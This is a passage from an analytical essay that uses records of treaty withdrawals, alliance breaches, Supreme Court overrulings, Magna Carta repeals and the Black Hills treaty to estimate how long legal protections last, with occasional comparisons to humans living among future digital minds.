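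By this definition 130 of the 532 died. About 16% of withdrawals, or one in six, preceded the death of the organisation. This sounds alarming, but the figure has no time limit, and organisations also die when nobody has left. In the data as a whole about 0.7% of organisations die each year. At that rate

1 − 0.993²⁵ ≈ 16%

of them would die within 25 years regardless of withdrawals. Looking backwards from the deaths, a withdrawal preceded only 12 of the 130. Most organisations that died did so with their membership intact, at least on paper.

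In the statistical analysis, too, a withdrawal by any one state has no significant effect on an organisation's risk of death, after controlling for its size, region and purpose and for the two world wars. The Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003 because it couldn't afford the annual contribution of $550,000. The organisation kept growing, and the Seychelles later rejoined. In 40% of cases, the departing state eventually rejoins.

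Mass departures are more dangerous. When a third of the members leave, an organisation's hazard of death is about three times as high as when nobody does. The coefficient that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report would imply a factor of more than four, so the exact size is uncertain. The League of Nations had 58 members at its height and 23 when it dissolved in 1946. Departures may cause an organisation to fail, or members may leave because they can see that it is already failing.

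Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also conclude that an organisation becomes less likely to die when the dominant power in its region leaves, because the shock leads to reform and often brings the power back. The United States returned to both the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, after using its absence to press for changes. But the statistical support is thin, because dominant powers left in only 39 of the yearly observations. No organisation died in those years, but at the average rate we would expect only about 0.3 deaths in 39 observations.

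### Withdrawals in clusters

An average exit rate is misleading if exits cluster. Schmidt's 572 unilateral exits affected only 222 of the 2,579 treaties, or about 9%. Had the exits fallen at random on treaties of equal size, about 20% would have lost at least one member. Part of the difference arises because some treaties have many more members than others, but part is probably because one exit prompted others or several had the same cause. Helfer draws a similar conclusion from his own count and suggests that a few treaties turn out badly for many of their parties. Older treaties are also more likely to have lost a member. Of the 265 concluded in 1945–49, 14% had lost one by 2004, compared with 3.5% of all treaties concluded since the war.

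The end of the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance in the Middle East, shows how quickly members can leave as a group. Iran, Pakistan and Turkey, three of its four members, announced their withdrawals in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution, and the alliance ended that same year.

More recent withdrawals fall outside both counts. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines. All five border Russia and cited the military threat from it. A departing state must explain its reasons in full, but the other members cannot block its withdrawal. The five left because their circumstances had changed at the same time, not because they objected to how the convention worked.

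A new government can withdraw from many treaties at once. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave dozens of international organisations. His first-term attempt to leave the WHO failed because the notice period of about a year had not run out when Joe Biden took office and cancelled the withdrawal.

These clusters matter to anyone relying on several treaties at once for protection. If each of five treaties had an independent 3% chance of losing a particular state within a century, the chance of all five losing it would be about 2 in 100 million. But if one election or one war can take the state out of all five, that chance could be nearly 3%.

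### Alliances that states broke

Most treaties require little of their members in an ordinary year, but a military alliance may require a state to go to war on another's behalf. Alliances are therefore a harder test of whether governments keep promises that have become burdensome.

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, traced what happened to 304 two-party alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. Of these, 34% ended because a member violated the agreement, 25% because the allies renegotiated and replaced it, 16% because it had served its purpose and the allies let it lapse, and 11% because a foreign power conquered a member. The remaining 14% were presumably still in force when the data ended. So about two in five of the alliances that ended did so because a member violated them.

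Leeds and Savun wanted to explain the endings that governments chose, whether by violation or renegotiation. An alliance that ends in conquest after five years cannot end in violation after ten, so they used a *competing risks* model, which estimates a separate hazard for each kind of ending.

Earlier researchers had looked at whether a state's power or government changed within the same five-year period in which the alliance ended. Leeds and Savun instead compared conditions in each year with those on the day the allies signed. They reasoned that governments only form alliances that seem worthwhile, so an alliance should become vulnerable when the reasons for signing no longer hold, whether those reasons disappeared suddenly or over thirty years.

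The results supported them. Alliances were more likely to end early after a large rise or fall in either member's power, a change in its political system, a decline in the outside threat, or a new alliance with a third state. A state that has grown weak is less useful to its ally, and one that has grown strong may no longer need an ally. An agreement between humans and digital minds would face the same risk if the digital population grows as Shulman and Bostrom expect. The balance of power would soon differ from what it was at signing, and the humans' help would matter less each year.

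Democracies were less likely to violate their alliances, and allies renegotiated fixed-term agreements more readily. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, a study of two-party alliances between 1919 and 2001, found that alliances of non-democratic states were more likely to end early when a new leader came to power with the support of different social groups than those that had backed the previous leader.

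Democracies may owe their good record as allies partly to their surroundings. Nieman and Gibler, in a guest post for the blog Political Violence at a Glance, argue that peaceful regions tend to produce democracies and that allies in those regions rarely need to call on each other, which makes their promises easy to keep. Any group of institutions with a good record, including the constitutions of rich and stable countries, could likewise have faced few tests.

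### Whether allies fought as promised

An alliance can also remain formally in force when a member fails to honour it. Researchers measure this by identifying wars that tested an alliance and checking what each ally did. Storm (2023) reviews the main results in *Measuring alliance reliability*, written for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

| Study | Period | What counts as keeping the promise | Share kept |
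|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Joining the ally's war | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | Joining the ally's war | 23% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1945 | Doing what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Doing what the treaty required | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | Defending the ally | 41% |

(In a footnote Storm gives Sabrosky's figure as 20%.)

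The jump from about a quarter to three-quarters comes largely from reading the treaties. The early studies asked only whether a state had fought alongside its ally. But some alliances only commit members to consult each other, stay neutral or not attack one another, and many apply only in certain places or against certain enemies. Leeds, Long and Mitchell checked what each treaty promised and whether the war triggered it. For example, when India attacked Pakistan in 1971, the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization's treaty didn't oblige the United States to help Pakistan, a fellow member, because the United States had limited its obligation to cases of communist aggression. But a separate 1959 agreement with Pakistan did commit the United States to help, so reading only the first treaty would be misleading. A later study, *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), also found that allies fulfilled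 their commitments about 75% of the time.

The drop from 75% to 50% has a different cause. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) uses the same approach but extends the record to 2003, and it reports a sharp difference between the earlier and later periods. If half of the tested commitments came before 1945 and half after, and the earlier rate was still 74.5%, the later rate would have to be about 25% for the overall rate to be 50%. The real division of cases may be quite different, so this only indicates how steep the decline could be.

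Governments did not necessarily become three times less honest. Storm points out that wars between states have been relatively rare since 1945, so few alliances have been tested, and those few may be unusual. The coding also counts a commitment as fulfilled only if the ally enters the war. The United States gave Taiwan military support in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 without becoming a party to a war, and the data record no fulfilled American commitment there or anywhere else after 1945. Yet most American alliances have lasted, which suggests that the allies valued them.

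The sample also has a selection bias that better coding can't fix, because it leaves out alliances that deter attack. Suppose that 100 states have defence pacts, and 90 of them live in peace. The other ten are attacked, and five receive the help they were promised. The recorded fulfilment rate is 50%, though only five of the 100 states were let down. Attackers also have good reason to choose victims whose allies look unreliable, which would make the tested alliances less reliable than average.

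For our purposes, however, the tested alliances may be the right cases to look at, because a promise to humans would matter most when powerful actors stood to gain by breaking it. An exit rate of 0.03–0.1% a year mostly reflects ordinary years, when keeping the treaty was easy. When alliances were tested and keeping them was hard, governments kept their word between two-fifths and three-quarters of the time.

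### What a low exit rate leaves out

States seldom leave treaties partly because many treaties don't require them to do anything new. Schmidt notes that some agreements merely write down existing policy. A landlocked country could belong to a treaty on coastal fishing for centuries and never be tempted to leave. Its long membership would lower the average exit rate but give us no evidence of how long a demanding commitment would last.

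States can also ignore a treaty without leaving it. The UN register doesn't record when a government quietly stops complying, so a count of exits misses these cases. Schmidt found that only 2 of the 222 initial exits broke the treaty's own rules for leaving. In 2003 the United Kingdom gave four days' notice instead of the required three months when it left a European agreement that exempted refugees from visas, and China left the International Rice Commission without notice. So few violations suggest that the register mostly records exits by governments willing to follow procedure. Refugees who depended on the visa agreement at least had a date on which it ended, while people whose government secretly stops complying with a treaty may find out only when they need its protection.

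States also choose which treaties to join, so governments that expect a commitment to become a burden can stay out. Helfer observes that a strict withdrawal clause discourages states that aren't serious from joining. The observed exit rate therefore comes mostly from states that expected to be able to comply. It may be a poor guide to how long a digital society would keep a treaty that humans drafted and imposed on it before it had any say.

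A state can also weaken a treaty by threatening to leave. The United States once gave notice that it would withdraw from the Warsaw Convention, which limited what airlines had to pay for accidents. It cancelled the notice after obtaining the changes it wanted. Helfer's count of exits does not include this case, because the threat succeeded and the United States stayed in.

The same tactic can help the weak. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, examined organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that withdrawal clauses were more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where each has a veto. Their explanation is that states which expect to be outvoted ask for a way out before they agree to join. In their model, membership is worth θ to a weak state, measured against having no organisation at all. The majority can then adopt policies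 that take an amount x from the weak state for its own benefit. The weak state is left with

θ − x.

If the minority can leave freely and get 0, it will leave once x exceeds θ, so a sensible majority keeps x at or below θ. If the minority can't leave, the vote places no upper limit on x. With a veto, the minority could keep x at zero.

In this model nobody ever needs to use the withdrawal clause, so the clause can give members a lot of protection even if none of them ever leaves. An absence of exits is also consistent with the majority taking almost everything that membership was worth. The clause protects a weak party only if that party has somewhere to go. Shulman and Bostrom foresee humans becoming a minority in a digital society. Those humans might have the legal right to leave its institutions but still need the same land, electricity and courts. Their alternative to membership would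 then be worth much less than 0, and the majority could raise x accordingly.

A state can also leave a treaty and rejoin on different terms. Helfer mentions Caribbean countries that withdrew from a human rights treaty and then tried to rejoin with a reservation about the death penalty. A table of memberships would show only a brief gap for such a country, even though the reservation may remove the only part of the treaty that mattered to a prisoner sentenced to death.

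## Legal rules: Supreme Court precedents and the clauses of Magna Carta

The Caribbean countries that tried to rejoin a human rights treaty with a reservation about the death penalty wanted to drop one rule and keep the rest. People who depend on the law often depend on a single rule, so they may learn little from how long a whole treaty or constitution lasts. Two long records let us trace individual rules. One is the decisions of the United States Supreme Court, which ruled on its first case in 1791. The other is the chapters of Magna Carta, the English charter of liberties, which entered the statute book in 1297. Parliament has since repealed most of the chapters.

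### Overruling, narrowing and disuse

A *precedent* is a past decision that courts treat as a reason to decide similar cases the same way. Lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court's precedents. The Court normally follows them too, a practice lawyers call *stare decisis* ("to stand by things decided"), but it can formally end a precedent by overruling it, just as a legislature can formally end a statute by repealing it.

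The Supreme Court can also weaken or effectively end a precedent without saying so. Murrill (2018), in *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent*, quotes the legal scholar Michael Gerhardt on two ways this happens. The Court can decide a new case in a way that contradicts the old one without acknowledging the conflict, or it can narrow the old rule "to the point of practical nullification", so that it hardly applies to anything.

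Courts usually narrow a precedent by *distinguishing* it, which means finding that the facts of a new case differ enough that the old rule doesn't apply. For example, a court might rule that police need a warrant to search a home. Later decisions might exempt garages, then rented rooms, then the homes of people on parole. Each exception looks small and the ruling remains good law, but fewer and fewer people can rely on it.

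Disuse is harder still to date, because people can stop applying a rule without any court or legislature acting. The thing it regulated may have disappeared, or officials may have stopped enforcing it. Researchers therefore need an indirect sign that a rule is falling out of use, and for precedents they have mostly used citations.

### Precedent as capital

William Landes and Richard Posner of the University of Chicago gave this method its theory. Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, compared the body of past decisions to a stock of capital, such as a factory's machines. Precedents supply information about what the law requires. That information loses value as new conditions arise that the judges hadn't foreseen, and courts replace it by deciding new cases. If δ is the share of value that the stock loses each year, the usual formula for capital gives

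stock next year = (1 − δ) × stock this year + new decisions.

Suppose δ is 8% and courts add 100 units of new precedent a year. The stock then settles at 100/0.08 = 1,250 units, where the 100 units lost each year equal the 100 added. The law as a whole can therefore stay equally informative even as each decision in it becomes less so. A person might have the same legal protection for a century while the cases that support it change every few decades.

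To measure the fading, Landes and Posner sampled 658 decisions from 1974 and 1975 by the federal courts of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court, and recorded the age of every precedent cited. The median age was 9.8 years for citations to Supreme Court cases and 4.3 years for citations to other courts' decisions.

The average age of the Supreme Court cases cited varied by subject, from 10 years in civil rights to 36 in tort and contract cases and 50 in disputes over the government's purchase of land. Civil rights law was young in 1974, so its precedents could not have been very old. The average age of citations therefore depends on how recently a field developed as well as how quickly its rules fall out of use.

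### The half-life of a citation

Following individual decisions forward in time avoids that problem. *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (Black and Spriggs, 2013) does this for the 6,299 decisions that the Supreme Court issued between its 1946 and 2004 terms. Between a decision's first and twentieth years, the rate at which the Supreme Court cited it fell by about 81%, and the rate at which the courts of appeals cited it fell by about 85%.

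We can turn such a fall into a *half-life*, the time in which citations drop by half, if we assume that they decay at a constant rate λ. After 19 years, 19% of the original rate is left, so

e^(−19λ) = 0.19, which gives λ ≈ 0.087 a year,

and the half-life is

ln 2 / 0.087 ≈ 8 years.

The same calculation for the courts of appeals gives about 7 years.

In a review for the legal site Jotwell, however, the political scientist Lee Epstein reports that much of the real decline comes early rather than at a constant rate. The predicted probability of citation drops by "25%" within five years of the decision and by only "4%" between years fifteen and twenty. These must be percentage points. If they were shares, the probability would have to fall by about 74% between years five and fifteen, and most of the decline would come in the middle.

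The table shows the difference this makes if the Court has a 55% chance of citing a decision in its first year, a value chosen to fit the figures in the review.

| Age of the decision | Chance of citation under constant decay | Chance of citation with the early drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 55% |
| 5 years | 39% | 30% |
| 15 years | 16% | 14% |
| 20 years | 10% | 10% |

With the early drop, the chance of citation halves in about five years at first, but later takes about ten years to halve. A single half-life of 8 years therefore fits the first two decades fairly well but fits later years poorly. It would leave a fifty-year-old precedent with 1.4% of its original citations, which is probably too few.

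Landes and Posner's older data also suggest that the rate of decay falls with age. The median age of citations for Supreme Court cases was 9.8 years, so under constant decay the mean would be 9.8/ln 2 ≈ 14 years. The actual mean was 19, because courts went on citing some very old decisions. The hazard in the invented town charters also fell with age, with heavy early losses and a few long-lived survivors.

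### Why fewer citations need not mean a weaker rule

A court decision can make a rule so clear that nobody goes to court over it. Landes and Posner called such a decision a "superprecedent" and noted that judges might never cite it, although it governs more conduct than the most cited cases. They thought superprecedents were probably rare, because a very specific decision settles few disputes and a very general one is seldom clear enough to prevent them.

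That argument works for the commercial and criminal appeals they studied, but the best protective norms may be exceptions. If every government accepts that it may not seize people's homes without a court order, no such seizures happen and judges have no reason to cite the case that forbade them. People who rely on a rule would hope for this outcome, whether or not it is rare.

Courts often cite an old decision less even though its rule still applies. Judges like to cite recent authority, so when the Court restates an old rule in a new decision, later courts cite the new one. The Court also has fewer than half as many occasions to cite any precedent, because it decided 1,471 cases in its 2005–24 terms, down from 3,269 in its 1965–84 terms.

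Citations can also mislead in the opposite direction. A court may cite a case to criticise or limit it, so a simple count may make a precedent under sustained attack look strong.

Supreme Court justices can stop citing a precedent without overruling it, and a lawyer could still rely on it if the same question came up again. Epstein notes that, of two cases decided in 1985, the justices still cite *United States v. Riverside Bayview Homes* but not *Cornelius v. Nutt*.

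### How often the Court overrules itself

The formal record looks far more stable. The Library of Congress lists a decision as overruled only if a majority of the Court said it was overruling it or used equivalent language. According to Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, which draws on this list, 236 of the Court's 29,202 rulings through the 2024 term overturned an earlier one. Some overturned several at once, and the counts in Pew's breakdown by age add up to 292 overturned decisions. The Court has therefore formally overruled about 1% of its rulings.

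The overturned decisions had stood for 29 years on average. Of the 292 decisions, 167 had lasted less than 25 years and only ten had lasted a century or more. The longest-lived was an admiralty decision of 1855, which the Court overruled in 1991, after 136 years.

The 29-year average covers only the 1% of precedents that have been overruled, so it should not be reported as the typical lifespan of a precedent. The data are an extreme case of right-censoring, because the other 99% have not been overruled.

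A hazard rate is more informative. Multiplying the number of rulings in each twenty-term period by their approximate age today gives about three million years of precedent altogether, so the average rate is

292 / 3,000,000 ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01% a year.

The rate is higher for modern precedents. *Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (Spriggs and Hansford, 2002) covers 5,971 decisions from the 1946–95 terms, of which the Court had overruled 97 by the end of that period. The study follows each decision for about 25 years on average, which gives an overruling rate of roughly 0.07% a year.

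The two rates differ partly because the three million years include thousands of nineteenth-century decisions that nobody has had reason to challenge. The Court has also become more willing to overrule precedents. It did so in 6 of its 4,901 rulings (0.1%) in 1885–1904, 69 of 3,269 (2.1%) in 1965–84, and 1.4% in the most recent twenty terms.

Even an overruling rate of 0.07% a year is far below the rate at which national constitutions end, which is about 3 to 5% a year. It is close to the rate at which states leave treaties, and it calls for the same caution because most precedents are not challenged in most years. The modern Court hears fewer than a hundred cases a year out of thousands of petitions, and it can decline a case that would force it to reconsider an old ruling. Nobody has counted how often the Court keeps a precedent that a majority of the justices would prefer to overrule,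 and someone relying on a rule for protection against powerful opponents would need that count.

The counts also depend on what a compiler accepts as an overruling. Another official list, the Constitution Annotated's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014), cautions that readers must deduce some overrulings from related cases and may disagree about them. In 2023, for instance, the Court struck down race-conscious university admissions without saying that it was overruling *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), which had allowed them. Justice Clarence Thomas, who was in the majority, wrote that *Grutter* was overruled for all intents and purposes.

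Overruling a precedent can also strengthen legal protections. In 2018 the Supreme Court repudiated *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), which had upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans. In 2020 it overturned two precedents, both almost 50 years old, that had let states convict defendants without a unanimous jury. Criminal procedure accounts for 27% of the rulings that overturned precedents but only 11% of all rulings, so defendants' rights change unusually often, though these figures don't show whether those rights expanded or shrank.

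### Which precedents fall

Spriggs and Hansford estimated which factors raise or lower the hazard of a precedent being overruled. In their model, as in the one Elkins and colleagues used for constitutions, each factor multiplies a baseline hazard.

| Feature of the precedent | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Each earlier decision in which the Court limited, questioned, criticised or distinguished it | 1.57 |
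| A majority of only one vote | 1.54 |
| Each concurring opinion (a separate opinion by a justice who agreed with the result) | 1.22 |
| Each point of ideological distance between the old majority and the present Court | 1.04 |
| A unanimous vote | 0.53 |
| A basis in a statute, not the Constitution | 0.52 |

The last ratio fits a rule of thumb among the justices, who are more willing to overrule their reading of the Constitution than their reading of a statute. Congress can correct a misread statute by passing a new one, but hardly anybody outside the Court can correct a misreading of the Constitution. Constitutional protections, which people tend to think of as the most secure, are therefore about twice as likely as statutory ones to be undone by the Court reversing itself.

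An average precedent has a 97.1% chance of surviving for fifty years. Spriggs and Hansford compared it with two hypothetical cases, both constitutional rulings by a one-vote majority. In the first, the Court drifts steadily away from the precedent until the ideological gap is as wide as any in the data, and the chance of surviving fifty years is 77.9%. In the second, the Court's ideology doesn't change but it treats the precedent negatively once every five years, and the chance is 19.6%.

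The figures differ so much because the effects of negative treatments multiply. Ten negative treatments raise the hazard by a factor of 1.574¹⁰, or about 93, while the widest ideological gap raises it by a factor of about 11. But few precedents have received ten negative treatments (the maximum in the data is eleven), so the figure of 19.6% depends heavily on the assumption that each treatment has the same proportional effect.

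Spriggs and Hansford conclude that legal norms matter more than the justices' policy preferences. This may understate the influence of ideology. Justices who dislike a precedent are likely to narrow it before overruling it, so a model that controls for past narrowing misses the influence ideology has through narrowing. Cape and Kastellec (2026), in *Precedent and Bargaining on the U.S. Supreme Court*, support this reading. They found that between 1953 and 2023, the Court was more likely to treat a precedent negatively the further the Court had moved ideologically from the majority that wrote it. This distance can grow as presidents replace retiring justices, even if no justice changes their views.

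The factors that affect overruling have almost no effect on how fast citations decline. Black and Spriggs found that the rate was nearly the same for statutory and constitutional precedents, and for precedents ideologically close to the Court and distant from it. Only a decision's own citation history had a noticeable effect, and that faded after about a decade. If declining citations were an early stage of overruling, the same factors should affect both, so this difference is a good reason not to treat the 8-year half-life as the lifespan of a legal rule.

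### Overrulings from 2022 to 2026

Several of the Court's best-known precedents have ended recently.

| Precedent | What it established | Overruled in | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Roe v. Wade* (1973) | A nationwide right to abortion | 2022 | 49 years |
| *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) | The core of *Roe*, with a looser test for state restrictions | 2022 | 30 years |
| *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) | Judges should defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute | 2024 | 40 years |
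| *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) | Congress may protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal | 2026 | 91 years |

These four precedents had stood for about 52 years on average, but they are prominent cases, not a representative sample. Pew found that all the precedents the Court overturned in its 2005–24 terms had lasted a mean of 38 years, compared with 29 over its whole history. This doesn't show that precedents have become more durable, because the Court had no precedent older than 60 years to overrule in 1850, and that maximum age has risen by a year every year since.

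*Humphrey's Executor* lost its force in stages. Congress had allowed the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a member anyway, and in 1935 the Court ruled against him. It reasoned that the commission's work was partly judicial and partly legislative, and so not an exercise of the president's executive power.

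*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, by the Congressional Research Service, recounts that courts at first applied *Humphrey's* broadly to other boards that Congress meant to be independent. The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) describes the precedent's decline. In a 1988 footnote, the Court conceded that the Federal Trade Commission's powers would by then count as executive "at least to some degree". In 2010 and 2020, it declined to extend *Humphrey's* to new kinds of agency. None of these decisions overruled the precedent, but each made it easier for the next Court to describe it as an oddity.

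In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming that either had done anything wrong. A trial judge ordered that Slaughter could return to work. The Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case, and on 29 June 2026 ruled six to three for the president. The majority held that almost nothing of *Humphrey's* was left, and that "if anything more is left", the Court overruled it.

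The lifespan of 91 years is correct if counted to the precedent's formal end, but Slaughter could not keep her post under the precedent even while it was still formally in force. Its loss of effect could be dated either to 2020, when the Court confined it to a narrow class of agencies, or to 2025, when a president ignored it and was not stopped.

Slaughter had also argued that Congress had relied on the precedent for decades in designing agencies. Reliance is one of the factors the Court weighs before overruling a case, along with the quality of the reasoning, how workable the rule is and whether it fits with related decisions. The majority wasn't persuaded, and treated the independence Congress had built as part of the problem. Murrill's survey of earlier cases suggests that such outcomes are hard to predict, because the Court has never given a complete list of factors or said how much each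 one counts.

*Roe* went through a similar process. In *Casey* the Court kept what it called *Roe*'s essential holding but threw out the framework that tied the state's powers to the three trimesters of pregnancy. States could now regulate abortion as long as they didn't place an "undue burden" on it. *Roe* therefore protected less in its last thirty years than in its first nineteen, though it is formally recorded as in force for all forty-nine.

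### Rulings that Congress has overridden

Some rulings still have effects after they formally end, whereas narrowing removes a rule's effect before then. If the Court has interpreted a statute, Congress can *override* the ruling by amending the statute. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), for example, the Court held that a woman had complained too late about years of unequal pay. Two years later, Congress changed the law so that each unequal pay cheque restarts the deadline.

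Brian Broughman and Deborah Widiss (2017), in *After the Override*, found that citations to a Supreme Court decision fell far less after Congress overrode it than after the Court overruled it, although an override should end a ruling's authority just as fully. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in citations to superseded cases with the change over the same years for cases that nobody had superseded. The gap remained when they counted only citations for the specific point that Congress had rejected, so it isn't just that courts kept using the sound parts of partly superseded cases. An overridden ruling that courts continue to rely on is known as a *shadow precedent*.

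Part of the explanation is probably that a statutory override is easier to miss than an overruling. When the Court overrules a case, it normally names the case, and every lower court has to take notice. A statute may not mention the case it overrides, so a busy lawyer or judge can miss the connection. Judges can also disagree about how far an override reaches. If two statutes contain the same phrase and Congress amends only one, a judge may decide that the old interpretation still governs the other.

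Some courts may keep applying a ruling after a legislature has overridden it. This can prolong protection for people who relied on the old ruling, but it can also prolong the harm if the legislature acted to rescue people from that ruling.

### Magna Carta in the statute book

Magna Carta provides a much longer record than any American source. King John issued the charter in June 1215, and the pope annulled it at John's request about ten weeks later. Under the rules of the constitutional census, it would have lasted only those ten weeks. But John's successors reissued it in shorter versions, and in 1297 Edward I confirmed a 37-chapter text that was entered on the statute roll. English law still recognises that text.

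Parliament repealed none of Magna Carta's clauses for more than five centuries. In 1828 it repealed the first, chapter 26, as part of a reform of the criminal law. That chapter had guaranteed free access to a writ that some accused people could use to have their case examined. A Statute Law Revision Act repealed the largest group in 1863, as one of a series of acts meant to clear away laws that were no longer in force or no longer necessary. Parliament then repealed smaller groups, including a chapter on the sheriff's court in 1887. It repealed the last group, which included chapters on fish weirs and foreign merchants, in 1969.

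Four chapters remain in England and Wales, at least in part:

- Chapter 1 guarantees the freedom of the English Church.
- Chapter 9 confirms the liberties of the City of London and other towns.
- Chapter 29 forbids the imprisonment or dispossession of a free man except by the judgment of his peers or the law of the land, and promises not to sell, deny or delay justice.
- Chapter 37 confirms the charter in general terms, which is why many accounts leave it out and count three.

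All of Magna Carta's chapters were still in force at age 530, and 11% remain in force at age 729. Their median lifespan is more than 550 years, about thirty times that of a national constitution. Few figures would better support the claim that legal protections can last almost indefinitely.

The lifespans of Magna Carta's clauses mostly measure how long the text stayed on the statute book, because English statutes don't lapse through disuse. Several of the early chapters limited what a lord could take from the heirs of his feudal tenants, including the profits of a child's land while the lord acted as guardian. Parliament abolished that system in 1660, which left these chapters with nothing to limit, but they stayed on the statute book for another 203 years. They were formally law for 566 years but had effect for at most 363.

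Chapter 34 was a dead letter for less time. It barred imprisonment on a woman's *appeal of murder*, a private prosecution by a relative of the victim, unless the victim was her husband. Appeals of murder had almost died out when William Ashford brought one in 1817 against Abraham Thornton, whom a jury had just acquitted of murdering Ashford's sister. Thornton demanded trial by battle, which nobody had fought in England for centuries. In 1818 the judges ruled that he was entitled to it because Parliament had never abolished the right. Ashford declined to fight, and Thornton went free. Parliament abolished both the appeal and trial by battle the next year, but did not repeal chapter 34 until 1863.

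The Thornton case shows that a disused legal rule can come back into use. A forgotten rule may still protect someone who thinks to invoke it, or it may again put people in danger.

### Chapters that survived without effect

Chapters of Magna Carta can lose their effect for different reasons. The feudal chapters lost theirs because the burden they limited had disappeared. Heirs were better off with neither the burden nor the limit, so these chapters should not be counted as lost protections.

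Chapter 1 of Magna Carta has promised since 1297 that the English Church shall be free and keep all its rights and liberties inviolate. In 1534 Henry VIII had Parliament declare him the Church's supreme head, and over the next six years the Crown closed the monasteries and took their property, in one of the largest expropriations in English history. Parliament had not repealed the guarantee, which is still in force today. But later acts of Parliament override earlier ones, so the guarantee bound the Crown only as long as Parliament was willing to uphold it.

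The same weakness affects chapter 29, the most celebrated chapter, whose wording has not changed since 1297. During the Second World War the British government detained citizens without trial under Defence Regulation 18B. Parliament had granted the power to do this, and detention under such a power counts as "the law of the land".

A fixed text can also gain force. Chapter 29 protected free men at a time when many English peasants were unfree. A statute of 1354 extended the promise of due process to every man "of what estate or condition" he might be, and seventeenth-century lawyers turned the chapter into an argument against arbitrary arrest by the king. Medieval kings confirmed the charter repeatedly (the jurist Edward Coke counted 32 confirmations), usually because their subjects had demanded it, so the text alone can't account for its long life.

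### Losing a charter piece by piece

When a country replaces its constitution, everybody can see it happen, which helps opponents coordinate, as Elkins and colleagues describe. Parliament instead repealed Magna Carta's chapters piecemeal over 141 years, often in long schedules of obsolete laws that few people would have read. Those repeals did little harm, since most of the chapters had already fallen out of use. But a legislature could remove protections still in use the same way, and its opponents would find it hard to agree on which repeal to fight.

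Rules also depend on one another. A right to property protects little without access to a court, and access to a court protects little if officials can ignore its orders. Suppose that a person's safety rests on five such rules, each with the 0.07% yearly hazard of a modern Supreme Court precedent. Each rule then has about a 7% chance of ending within a century. If the five end independently, the chance that at least one ends in that time is about 30%. If losing any one would leave the person exposed, the yearly hazard to their safety is nearly five times that of a single precedent. Counting rules that a court has narrowed or that officials no longer obey would raise it further.

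## Promises made to weaker peoples

When a strong state makes a treaty with a small nation on its border, or guarantees the rights of a minority, the protected people usually can't enforce the promise alone, and they may grow weaker relative to the other side every year. Americans who object when the Supreme Court overrules a precedent have far more options, since they can vote, lobby and bring new cases. If Shulman and Bostrom are right that digital minds would soon outnumber and outpace humans, humans would be in a similar position to the protected people. Most treaties are a less useful comparison because states of comparable strength make them with each other.

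Nobody has compiled a census of such promises like the one for constitutions. The six cases here, from the United States, Hong Kong, Poland and Finland, were selected as examples, so they can show how such promises fail or survive but not how often they fail. Some writers expect shared institutions to protect humans from digital minds, which is an important difference from these cases. Few Sioux, for example, were American citizens in 1877, and the Sioux had little part in American courts or markets.

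### The Black Hills

The Sioux negotiated the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie from a fairly strong position. For two years the Oglala leader Red Cloud and his allies had attacked army forts along a road to the Montana goldfields, and the government wanted peace. In the treaty, reproduced in Oklahoma State University's *Treaty with the Sioux*, the United States reserved what is now South Dakota west of the Missouri River, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. The government also agreed to keep unauthorised outsiders off the reservation, abandon the forts and close the road. No sale of shared reservation land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it.

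Other terms gave the Sioux less than they seemed to. The Sioux could hunt on some land outside the reservation only "so long as the buffalo may range thereon" in large enough numbers, and commercial hunters nearly wiped out the buffalo within fifteen years. If someone harmed a Sioux person or stole their property, an American official investigated and his superiors in Washington made the binding decision. The government promised food rations for only four years after a person settled on the reservation.

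The army did leave the forts that summer. But in 1874 an expedition under George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills, and miners followed. Soldiers turned some away until November 1875, when President Grant quietly decided that the army would stop resisting them. War broke out in 1876. The Sioux and Cheyenne defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn, and that August Congress refused to fund any more food for the Sioux until they gave up the Hills. Many Sioux now depended on that food, and the four years of promised rations had already ended for those who had settled early.

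According to Scherer's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (2004), only about 10% of the adult men signed the new agreement, and they did so under military duress. Congress enacted it anyway in 1877 and took about 7 million acres. The promise to keep outsiders away had lasted seven years in practice, and the boundary had lasted nine years in law.

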